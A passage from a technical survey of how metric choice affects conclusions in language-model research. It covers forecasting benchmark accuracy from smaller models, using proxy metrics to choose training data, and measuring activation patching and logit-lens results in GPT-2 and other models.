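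3. *Check the size of the test.* If a small model gets zero out of $n$ questions right, report that its accuracy could be as high as about $3/n$. Add questions if possible, or use the probability of the correct answer, which does not require waiting for a rare success.

4. *Fill in the gaps.* Test more models around the claimed threshold. If none exist, say how large the gap is, since a 26-fold difference in size leaves plenty of room for a gradual rise.

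5. *Look for a bend in the loss.* Plot the loss on the correct answers against model size with both axes logarithmic. A power law is a straight line on such a chart. If the line stays straight where exact match jumps, the metric is a sufficient explanation. A bend at the same place suggests that something else changed too. Wei and colleagues saw one on all three of the written tasks they examined this way.

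6. *Look at individual questions.* An average can hide a model that has mastered half the questions and failed the rest, or groups of questions with opposite trends. Sort the questions by difficulty using models that are not in the chart.

7. *Repeat the training.* Train several models with different seeds on both sides of the threshold, and report the share that succeed as well as the average. Where this costs too much, say that each point is a single run.

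8. *Forecast before testing.* To claim that a jump was unpredictable, fit forecasts to the smaller models and record them before scoring the larger ones. One failed method is weak evidence, because a better method might have succeeded.

9. *Look inside the model.* To claim a new mechanism, find the components responsible, follow them through saved copies from training, and intervene on their formation. If that isn't feasible, limit the claim to the model's behaviour.

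## Predicting benchmark scores from smaller models

Training a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so developers first try to predict the result from smaller models. Some need to predict a score, such as the accuracy a planned model will reach on MMLU, while others need only a ranking, such as which of two training datasets will produce the better model.

Loss on ordinary text usually falls smoothly as models grow, but accuracy on a particular benchmark is harder to extrapolate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Many researchers therefore track a smoother measure and hope that accuracy will follow it. For example, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports bits per byte and eight-task averages alongside accuracy on a single benchmark, because single-task accuracy varies so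 much between checkpoints.

### From log-probability to accuracy

In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for where the smooth trend breaks down. To score a multiple-choice question, a program computes the log-probability of the correct option, then its probability, then its probability normalised over the answer choices, and finally the Brier score or accuracy.

The first two numbers depend only on the correct option. The third also depends on the wrong options, because it divides by the total probability of all the listed options. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.40. Its log-probability is −0.92, but the scores that use the wrong options depend on how the model distributes the remaining 0.60.

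| Where the remaining 0.60 goes | Choice-normalised probability | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to each wrong option | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1 |
| All of it to one wrong option | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.05 to each wrong option, 0.45 to other text | 0.73 | 0.10 | 1 |

If these rows were three sizes of model, someone could forecast the log-probability perfectly and still not know which sizes would answer correctly. A choice-normalised probability above 0.5 for the correct option guarantees a right answer, and with four options, a probability below 0.25 guarantees a wrong one. Between those values, the result depends on the probability of the most likely wrong option.

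Schaeffer and colleagues measured how the choice of metric affects the correlation between models' scores and their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. They calculated this correlation for each question in twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, using five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was log-probability. Switching to probability made no difference to rank correlations. Normalising over the answer options cut the share to about 40%. Switching from there to the Brier score changed little, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed much the same pattern.

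The Brier score result matters to the debate over sudden abilities because rescoring with the Brier score made some jumps disappear. The score changes smoothly with the probabilities it uses, but those probabilities already depend on the wrong options as well as the correct one, so a smooth curve can still be hard to extrapolate.

Part of the final drop, from the choice-normalised measures to accuracy, occurs because accuracy on one question can only be 0 or 1, which limits its rank correlation with compute. Even if the answer changes from wrong to right once and stays right, the correlation is at most about 0.87, and it exceeds 0.75 only if the change comes roughly in the middle half of the models. This limit doesn't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, because both of those measures are continuous.

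Schaeffer and colleagues computed their correlations from the scores of whole model families and did not test whether the smaller models' scores predict those of the larger ones. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, but for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

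They also argue that averaging over questions won't solve the problem, because the average probability on wrong options doesn't show whether any single wrong option beat the right one. That is true, but average accuracy may still be predictable. If a thousand questions each flip at a different model size, their average can be smooth, and a forecaster could fit a curve to it without modelling the wrong options.

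### Choosing training data with small models

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections, with three random seeds. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the small models correctly predicted which one gave the billion-parameter model higher accuracy. Their measure, *decision accuracy*, is the share of correct predictions; random guessing would score 50%.

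Ranking the collections by the average accuracy of 150-million-parameter models on ten benchmarks was right about 80% of the time. None of eight methods for extrapolating from several sizes did better for the same compute. They then kept accuracy as the target and replaced it, in the small models only, with four continuous measures:

- the probability of the correct option
- the total probability of all the listed options
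- the choice-normalised probability of the correct option
- the *margin*, which is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong one.

At most small model sizes, the first two measures were at least as good as any other, and on five of the ten benchmarks they were clearly better. On the other five, all the measures were nearly indistinguishable. Over the last tenfold increase in compute before the target, accuracy, the margin and the choice-normalised probability tended to overtake the first two measures, which sometimes got worse.

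A likely reason is that the measures differ in both noise and relevance. Suppose random variation between training runs gives accuracy a standard deviation of 1 point. If two collections truly differ by 0.2 points in a tiny model, comparing one run of each gives the right order only 56% of the time. If they differ by 1 point in a larger model, this rises to 76%. The probability of the correct option can separate the collections much earlier, but its main flaw is that it ignores whether a wrong option is even more likely, and more precision can't fix that. Margin and choice-normalised probability account for the wrong options, so like accuracy they become more useful as the models improve.

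The total probability works well, which is surprising at first because it rises when a model assigns higher probability to wrong answers. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may indicate whether the training text covered the benchmark's subject. This makes it useful for choosing training text, but it would be a poor measure of what a model knows.

Changing the measure helped most on programming tasks that the small models rarely solved. On two of these, HumanEval and MBPP, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80%. On two mathematics benchmarks, it stayed near chance with either measure. It exceeded 80% only when Magnusson and colleagues also changed the target, using the small models to predict the large model's probability on the correct answer instead of its accuracy.

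### When bits per byte helps

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to tell, with little compute, whether a benchmark is useful for such decisions. Their *signal* is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Their *noise* is the standard deviation of scores over the last few saved copies from a training run, also divided by the average. Neither alone predicted decision accuracy well, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with it.

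They then replaced each benchmark's usual metric with the bits per byte of the correct answer. This raised decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks and lowered the error of forecasts for a 13-billion-parameter model on 73%. In the table below, results from 150-million-parameter models are used to make decisions about 1-billion-parameter models, and forecast errors are relative to the true value.

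| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, usual metric | Decision accuracy, bits per byte | Forecast error, usual metric | Forecast error, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 68.3% | 95.3% | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 46.0% | 76.7% | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 93.0% | 93.0% | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3% | 72.7% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
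| CommonsenseQA | 68.7% | 65.7% | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| Jeopardy (trivia) | 82.0% | 83.0% | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 59.7% | 61.7% | 7.6% | 27.8% |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 64.7% | 55.0% | 67.1% | 12.9% |

The gains are largest where small models almost never produce a correct answer, as in programming and maths. On PIQA and CommonsenseQA, bits per byte was slightly worse by both tests. On Jeopardy and SQuAD, it barely improved the decisions and made the forecasts much worse, although relative errors can exaggerate this when the true value is small. In a related test on SQuAD, for example, a 32% error was only about 0.05 bits per byte.

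The columns also have different prediction targets. Heineman and colleagues used the same metric for the small and large models, so the bits-per-byte columns show how well a small model's bits per byte predicts a large model's bits per byte. The 76.7% figure for GSM8K doesn't mean that bits per byte in a small model predicts which large model will solve more maths problems. *DataDecide* tested that kind of prediction using the probability of the correct answer, and on maths the results were close to chance. Part of the improvement in *Signal and Noise* therefore comes from choosing an easier target.

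That can still be worth doing. If the large models also score near zero, accuracy can't rank them either, and bits per byte may be the only usable measure. But a developer who wants a model that gets maths problems right has to establish separately that lower bits per byte leads to more correct answers.

### Forecasting accuracy directly

The usual way to forecast accuracy has two stages. A researcher first predicts the log-probability of the correct answer from compute, then uses a second curve to convert it to accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared this with a single curve from compute to accuracy. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Their curve is

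$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $C$ is training compute, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted for each benchmark, and $Q$ is accuracy. On multiple-choice tests they rescale accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. If a tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, a model with $Q$ at 0.09 goes to 0.30, then 0.55, then 0.74. The formula has the same shape as the one for the probability of a single token in the previous section, but here it describes a whole benchmark and there is no theory behind it.

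Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curves to smaller models and tested them on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The single curve had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method. They attribute the larger errors to mistakes in the first stage feeding into the second. The smooth measures (log-probability, loss and the Brier score) all tracked accuracy closely, with an $R^2$ above 0.95. A close fit between a smooth measure and accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the measure will forecast accuracy well.

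This is the best evidence that average accuracy can be predictable even when results on single questions are erratic. But the test conditions were fairly favourable. All the models used one architecture and training recipe, and the fits left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. The method therefore can't predict when a model will rise above chance, which is often what people most want to know. The training text also mattered a great deal, and models trained on web text alone stayed near chance on code and maths.

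The second stage could also be weak because a single average discards too much information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extrapolate accuracy from earlier accuracy scores and losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its mean absolute error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a logistic curve.

### Proxy metrics from expert solutions

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also use token-level information. They give a model a worked solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and record the tested model's predictions for each token. A model too weak to solve the problem may still assign a high probability to the next step, given the earlier ones. They compute ten quantities, including the rank of the expert's token and whether it is among the model's five most likely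 tokens, and average each with eight sets of weights. Some weights emphasise rare tokens, for example, or tokens where the model's prediction is uncertain. This gives 80 candidate proxy metrics from one pass over each solution.

The first test used 18 reasoning models and hard benchmarks that had not been used to choose or fit the proxy. The loss on ordinary web text had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with accuracy. A single proxy metric reached 0.54, and a weighted combination reached 0.81. On the DataDecide models, the best single proxy had a decision accuracy above 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Ranking by benchmark accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the proxy to reach the same decision accuracy.

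The DataDecide result is probably somewhat optimistic. Patel and colleagues tried all 80 proxy metrics on the same 25 collections and highlighted the best, which will tend to look better there than it would on new data. Their ranking of unseen benchmarks is more convincing because they chose the proxy beforehand.

In a third test, Patel and colleagues forecast a model's final accuracy from early in its training, with 18 times as many training steps still to run. The typical error was 2.4 points with a proxy metric, 5.9 with the loss on web text and 5.5 with compute alone. But the proxy was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA it was off by 6.9 points while the compute forecast was almost exact, and on ARC-Easy it was off by 4.9 points while the loss forecast was off by 0.1. The test used one training run of one 7-billion-parameter model. Patel and colleagues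 found no proxy metric that was best in every setting, so anyone using the method has to choose one for their task and needs known scores to check it against.

### When a smooth measure is a good stand-in

The definition of choice-normalised probability splits the log-probability of the correct option into two parts:

$$\log p(\text{correct}) = \log(\text{total probability of the options}) + \log(\text{choice-normalised probability})$$

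In the third row of the first table, for example, −0.92 is the sum of −0.60 and −0.32. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) calls the negatives of these two parts the *format term* and the *decision term*. Accuracy depends only on how the model divides its probability among the options, so the format term does not affect it.

A smooth measure is a poor predictor of accuracy when most of its change comes from the format term. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.02 to 0.08 and that of the only plausible wrong option from 0.03 to 0.12. The log-probability of the correct option rises by 1.39, but its choice-normalised probability stays at 0.40 and the model still gets the question wrong.

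Schaeffer and Koyejo scored 49 models with various tokenisers on four benchmarks, using both option letters and answer text. In every case the format term accounted for more of the difference in bits per byte than the decision term. With letters this was almost inevitable, because all the models performed at chance and there were no real differences in ability to detect. The results for answer text are better evidence, though they show the effect of changing the tokeniser rather than the scale.

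Untrained models can have the same benchmark accuracy but very different bits per byte. A model that gives every token in a vocabulary of about a million the same probability needs 20 bits for " B", which is two bytes long, so it scores 10 bits per byte. The same kind of model with a vocabulary of a few hundred tokens scores 4.34. Both have an accuracy of 22.95% on MMLU. Bits per byte corrects for the number of tokens in a text, but it doesn't make tokenisers fully comparable.

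For trained models the evidence is less clear. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models trained on the same text have the same abilities when their losses are equal, even if their tokenisers differ. But among 85 models that differed mainly in tokeniser, Schaeffer and Koyejo found correlations between bits per byte and benchmark scores of only −0.30 to +0.02. A useful measure would have a strong negative correlation with the scores. Noise explains some of this, since the models were close in quality, but it can't easily explain the result on BLiMP, a grammar test, which had the least noisy scores and the weakest correlation.

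The problem arises with compression as well as with tokenisers. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) examined models that had lost precision through compression. The correlation between accuracy and perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, was 0.77 on HellaSwag and 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Compression can lower the probability of every answer option without changing which one is most likely.

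The split above doesn't work for written answers, because nobody can add up the probabilities of all the correct solutions. Bits per byte on a reference solution to a maths problem depends partly on how likely the model is to word the solution that way, while the benchmark score depends only on the final number.

This suggests a rule for choosing what to extrapolate:

- **If small models are near chance,** use the probability or log-probability of the correct answer, or bits per byte, provided that the models share a tokeniser and prompt format and that the measure has already ranked some larger models in the same order as accuracy.
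- **If accuracy is clearly above chance,** extrapolate accuracy itself, or use the margin or choice-normalised probability to reduce noise.
- **If the options' total probability accounts for most of the change,** don't treat the log-probability as a forecast of accuracy, however smooth its curve is.

For multiple-choice questions, checking the last condition takes no extra runs, because the program has already computed the probability of every option.

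## Finding which parts of a model produce a behaviour

To find out which part of a model produces a behaviour, researchers alter one part, run the model again and measure how much a score changes. The parts that appear important depend on which score the researchers use.

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which copy information between token positions, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both usually counted from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

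### Measuring the effect of a patch

Activation patching needs two similar prompts with different answers. In the name task, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", with the answer "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt with the answer "John".

The researcher saves every component's activation from the clean run, then repeats the corrupted run once for each component, replacing that component's activation with the saved one.

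Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −2.1 after a patch to one head. The normalised effect is then

$$\frac{-2.1 - (-3.5)}{3.5 - (-3.5)} = \frac{1.4}{7.0} = 0.20$$

so the head restores a fifth of the difference. A head that lowered the logit difference to −4.2 would score −0.10.

This fraction is unstable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. If the gap were 0.1, a change of 0.05 would count as half the behaviour. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* therefore keeps only prompt pairs with a gap above 0.5. It also drops pairs where the logit difference has the wrong sign for either prompt. For GPT-2 small, this left 4,721 of 9,532 pairs before the gap rule was applied. So the metric affects which prompts a study examines as well as how it scores them.

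Patching clean activations into a corrupted run shows which components are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run shows which are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the two methods can identify different components. If the behaviour needs both components A and B, restoring only one doesn't bring it back, but corrupting either one disrupts it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and corrupting only one has no effect.

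Some models also have backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so a head that normally contributes 1 logit would appear to contribute 0.3.

A patch's total effect combines the component's direct effect on the output with its indirect effect through later layers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* isolates the direct effect by swapping the component's output just before the final normalisation, where it can't affect any later layer.

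### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

In 2022 Meng and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject (such as "The Eiffel Tower"). Zhang and Nanda re-examined this with 145 pairs of prompts, such as a prompt for the Eiffel Tower's city paired with one for Kinkakuji Temple's. They corrupted prompts either by swapping in the other subject or by adding random noise to the subject's token embeddings.

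They restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time, at each token position. They then summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided this by the same sum for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio under probability | Ratio under logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subject replaced | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise added | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With replaced subjects, someone using probability would conclude that the last subject token matters more than four times as much as the middle ones, which would strongly support the hypothesis. Someone using logit difference would find the two almost equal, or the middle tokens more important if noise were added instead. The comparison appears to treat all the middle tokens together, so a ratio of 0.77 doesn't mean that any single middle token matters more than the last one.

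Measuring by probability likely exaggerates the contrast, because probability rises slowly at first and then quickly as the correct token's logit increases. Suppose the correct token's logit is 5 below that of the only other likely token. A patch that adds 4 to the correct token's logit raises its probability by 0.26, and a patch that adds 2 raises it by 0.04. The first patch has twice the effect of the second by logit difference but more than six times the effect by probability. Zhang and Nanda did not test this explanation, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probability makes patching plots too sharp for the same reason.

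The results also depended on how the prompt was corrupted and how many layers were restored at once. At the last subject token, the peak around layer 16 was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced subjects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, restoring five layers together gave a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible and patching single layers first.

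### Which attention heads each metric detects

Zhang and Nanda also patched every attention head in GPT-2 small on 500 prompts from the name task. Wang and colleagues had already traced this behaviour by hand, so the patching results could be checked against their findings. *Name movers* (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) copy the right name to the output. Other heads detect the repeated name and direct the name movers' attention away from it. Two *negative name movers*, 10.7 and 11.10, make the right name less likely.

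Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect.

| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" replaced by "Mary" | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
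| Noise added to second "John" | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| "Mary" and first "John" replaced by unrelated names | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| | Probability | 9.9 | none |
| | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |

In the first group of rows, the metrics differ over only one head. In the last group, probability misses two of the three name movers, and only the logit difference detects the harmful heads.

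When noise is added to the prompts, head 0.10 appears harmful if measured by probability or KL divergence, although Wang and colleagues found that it helps to detect the repeated name. The noise itself is a likely cause. The name-mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name in clean prompts, but with noise they split it almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information.

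No metric detects more than one name mover unless the corruption changes the names in the opening clause. A head can therefore be missed with any metric if the original and corrupted prompts don't differ in the information it carries.

The cut-off of two standard deviations is also somewhat arbitrary. If the effects of the 144 heads followed a normal distribution, six or seven would lie beyond it regardless of what the heads did. The detections here are credible mainly because they match the earlier manual analysis. When the task was instead to complete a Python function's documentation, all three metrics detected heads 3.0 and 3.6 under both types of corruption, which is better evidence than any one of those detections alone.

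### Components that make the model worse

Head 11.10 went undetected when measured by probability because the right name's probability was already low. Replacing the second "John" leaves "Mary" with an average probability of 0.03, so no patch can lower the average by more than 0.03. A harmful head counted as detected only if patching it lowered the average by about 0.027. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which was below the threshold even though it removed roughly three-quarters of the remaining probability.

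The next table shows what happens when a patch adds 2 to the correct name's logit or subtracts 2 from it, with the other logits fixed. The starting points are averages from Zhang and Nanda's experiments, and the changes follow from the softmax.

| Condition | Starting probability | Change if the logit rises by 2 | Change if the logit falls by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All names replaced by unrelated ones | 0.0005 | +0.003 | −0.0004 |
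| Second "John" replaced | 0.03 | +0.156 | −0.026 |
| Noise added to second "John" | 0.13 | +0.395 | −0.110 |
| Clean prompt | 0.48 | +0.392 | −0.369 |

The logit difference changes by 2 in every cell, but in the second row, probability makes a helpful component appear six times as important as an equally strong harmful one. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names, they detected both negative name movers with the logit difference but neither with probability.

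As the last row suggests, one remedy is to patch corrupted activations into the clean run, where both kinds of component have room to show an effect. Another is to use log-probability, which has no lower limit. In the second row, log-probability falls by 1.97 when the logit falls by 2.

Dividing the change in probability by its starting value does not remedy this well. Zhang and Nanda found that a metric of this kind, used in an earlier study of arithmetic, produced extremely sharp peaks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, because the starting probabilities were tiny. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 counts as a gain of 9,900%, but no fall can exceed 100%, so harmful components remain hard to see.

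Datta and colleagues use two metrics to study how late layers suppress correct answers in letter counting. To find the components involved, they take the logit of the correct count minus the average logit of the other two counts. To measure the suppression, they compare the probability of the correct count with that of the model's answer. This division is sensible because the logit metric credits each component in proportion to what it adds, and the probability metric shows how much the suppression affects the output.

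### Half the logit difference but few flipped answers

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda patched a single direction in a set of activations rather than a whole component. This changes the activations only along that direction. They looked for a direction that GPT-2 small uses to represent whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, using an optimiser to find the directions with the largest effect on the logit difference.

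They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, to make the model choose the wrong one. They measured the share of the logit difference that each patch removed and the share of predictions that flipped to the wrong name. If a patch removes 100% of the difference, the model has no preference between the names on average, and if it removes more than 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

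| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

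Patching the MLP direction reduces the right name from about 33 times as likely as the wrong one to about 6 times. This rarely flips the prediction, so the direction looks unimportant by that measure, but it carries nearly half the signal as measured by logit difference. Patching three such components together would flip the answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because of cases like this.

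That argument is good in general, but here the model doesn't normally use the direction. Patching the whole MLP, which contains the direction, slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The optimiser had combined two directions. One varies between the prompts but cannot affect the output, and the other can affect the output but barely varies between the prompts.

For example, a small network could turn an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and output twice the second value plus the third. The first value never affects the output and the second is normally zero, so the output normally depends only on the third. With an input of 1, the hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$ and the output is 1. Patching from an input of 5 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ changes the hidden values to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output to 5. An input of 5 would give the same output, even though the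 patch leaves the third value unchanged.

No output metric could reveal the problem with this patch, because it has exactly the intended effect on the output. The low flip rate in GPT-2 small happened to hint at a problem, but on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that did flip answers. Those effects also disappeared when they kept only the part of each direction that could affect the output. Checks like those in the table distinguish such directions from the residual-stream direction. Restricting that direction to the part that the name movers read, or patching the whole stream, left most of its effect intact.

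An intervention can also remove more than 100% of the logit difference on average without flipping most answers. Intervening on a second residual-stream direction removed 111.5% of the logit difference but flipped only 45.1% of predictions. A few very large changes can raise the average, so a study should report both the average and the percentage of predictions flipped.

### When an answer appears across the layers

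Patching needs an extra run for each component. A faster method, the *logit lens*, takes the residual stream after some layer, applies the model's final normalisation and conversion to logits, and treats the result as a prediction. Logit lens plots usually show the top token at each layer with its probability, rank or a measure of uncertainty.

The layer at which an answer appears to emerge depends on the criterion used to detect it. In the invented example below, a 12-layer model completes "The capital of Illinois is". The right answer is "Springfield" and the foil is "Chicago".

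| After layer | Probability of "Springfield" | Rank of "Springfield" | Probability of "Chicago" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0002 | 900 | 0.0001 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 12 | 0.03 | −1.10 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.05 | 2.64 |

"Springfield" first ranks above "Chicago" at layer 4, enters the top 20 at layer 6, becomes the top token at layer 8, and exceeds a probability of 0.5 only at layer 12.

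Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found a similar gap in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, all the options usually reached the top ranks of the vocabulary in the first half of the layers, but the models settled on one of them later. Researchers would therefore conclude that the answer emerges in the first half if they used a threshold on its rank, but in the second half if they compared it with the other options.

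They checked this by patching activations from a sentiment question into an MMLU question. When the patch was in the early layers, the model still answered with A, B, C or D, but when it was in later layers, the model answered "positive" or "negative". In most of the models, this switch happened near the layer where the top-ranked tokens were exactly the available options. In Llama 3 8B, that criterion placed the switch too late because near misses, such as a lowercase letter, took some of the top ranks.

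Comparing only the answer options gives a different result. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ranked the four option letters against one another at each layer. On 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 26% to 87% at layer 25 of 36 and then stayed almost level. They interpret such a jump as the point where a model commits to its answer.

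This interpretation fits Qwen better than Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 25% to 45% at layer 18 of 32 and then to 59% by the final layer. The decision layer is defined as the one where the final answer's average rank improves most, so every model has one, even if the change is gradual. Ranking only four letters also can't show whether the model is close to writing any letter.

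The metrics can agree when the change is abrupt. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used patching to find the last layer at which the median normalised logit difference was below 0.1. This was layer 16 for Llama 3.1 8B, 17 for Mistral 7B and 27 for Gemma 2 9B. In all three models, the logit-lens probability of the correct option was near chance at that layer and passed 0.4 at the next one. The patching effect rose above 0.66 within two layers, so almost any reasonable threshold would have identified nearly the same layer.

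A logit difference can also reveal a temporary preference that the correct token's rank would hide. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) compared capitals with better-known cities across the layers of 18 language models. OLMo 2 13B favoured the better-known city in its middle layers and the capital later. Throughout their layers, GPT-2 favoured the better-known city while Llama 3.1 405B favoured the capital. The paper's measure of decision time requires the correct answer to stay ahead, so it doesn't count a brief early lead like the one at layer 4 in the example.

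Results depend on the lens as well as the metric. A *tuned lens* adds a learned correction for each layer, trained to make that layer's prediction match the model's final prediction. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the tuned lens with the logit lens on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. At layer 7, the logit lens ranked the correct token first 17.0% of the time. The tuned lens nearly matched that by layer 5, at 16.2%.

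The lenses differ most in early layers. Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned lens mostly produced very common words there. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the tuned lens's top predictions, and about 80% of these predictions had changed by the final layer. The logit lens mostly produced rarer tokens, probably because it decodes early layers badly. If the correct answer is "the", it may rank first in early layers only because it is a good guess for any text. This may partly explain their finding that words such as determiners first reach the top rank around layer 5, while nouns and verbs reach it closer to layer 20.

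The choice of lens barely matters for some purposes. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on lens readings from all layers to predict whether an answer was right. On trivia questions with Llama 3 8B, the AUC was 0.790 with the logit lens and 0.782 with the tuned lens.

Neither lens shows which information a model uses to produce its output. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that a model may rely on information that never appears as a top token. Supporting a claim that a layer produces an answer therefore also requires patching.

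### Where KL divergence and accuracy fit

KL divergence is useful when there is no natural foil, or when any change in the output matters. Zhang and Nanda calculate how much a patch reduces the divergence from the clean output:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \parallel P_{\text{corrupted}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \parallel P_{\text{patched}})$$

A negative result means the patch moved the output further from the clean run. This does not necessarily make the right answer less likely, so a component that looks harmful under KL divergence needs a second check.

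One task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", where any year after 1745 is acceptable. Zhang and Nanda's logit difference for this task was the sum of the logits for all later years minus the sum for all earlier years. There are more later years than earlier ones, so a component that raises every year's logit equally would raise the score even though it doesn't distinguish later years from earlier ones. Averaging the logits within each set avoids this problem, as does using KL divergence. In tests with replaced years, only KL divergence detected attention head 10.7, whose effect was harmful, and only the logit difference detected head 10.4.

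The choice of metric doesn't always matter. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Weight Patching* (2026) found nearly identical maps of important components whether it used KL divergence or the similarity of internal activations. That comparison covered one task and relied on visual inspection.

Accuracy is a suitable metric for the final test of an explanation. If a researcher claims that a group of components controls the model's answer, patching the whole group should change that answer, and Heimersheim and Nanda expect all metrics to agree in this case.

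Accuracy can still change merely because a patch damages the model. To guard against this, *Test, then Route* (2026) counts a flip between answers A and B only if their combined probability is at least 0.30. If a patch left them with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.005, the flip wouldn't count. The paper also reports the share of the logit difference recovered, but without this threshold, so the combined probability is worth reporting alongside it.

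### What to check when metrics disagree

The first three checks need no extra runs if the researcher has saved the logits.

1. *Look at the unpatched runs.* If the correct answer's probability is near zero in the corrupted run, probability can't rule out harmful components. If the clean and corrupted logit differences are close, normalised effects are unreliable.
2. *Split the logit difference.* Check the log-probabilities of the answer and the foil separately. If both fell, the patch may have damaged the model. If both rose, it may have promoted names or option letters in general.
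3. *Look for a threshold.* If the logit difference moved but accuracy didn't, check the margin on each prompt. The component may make a real contribution that is too small to change the answer alone.
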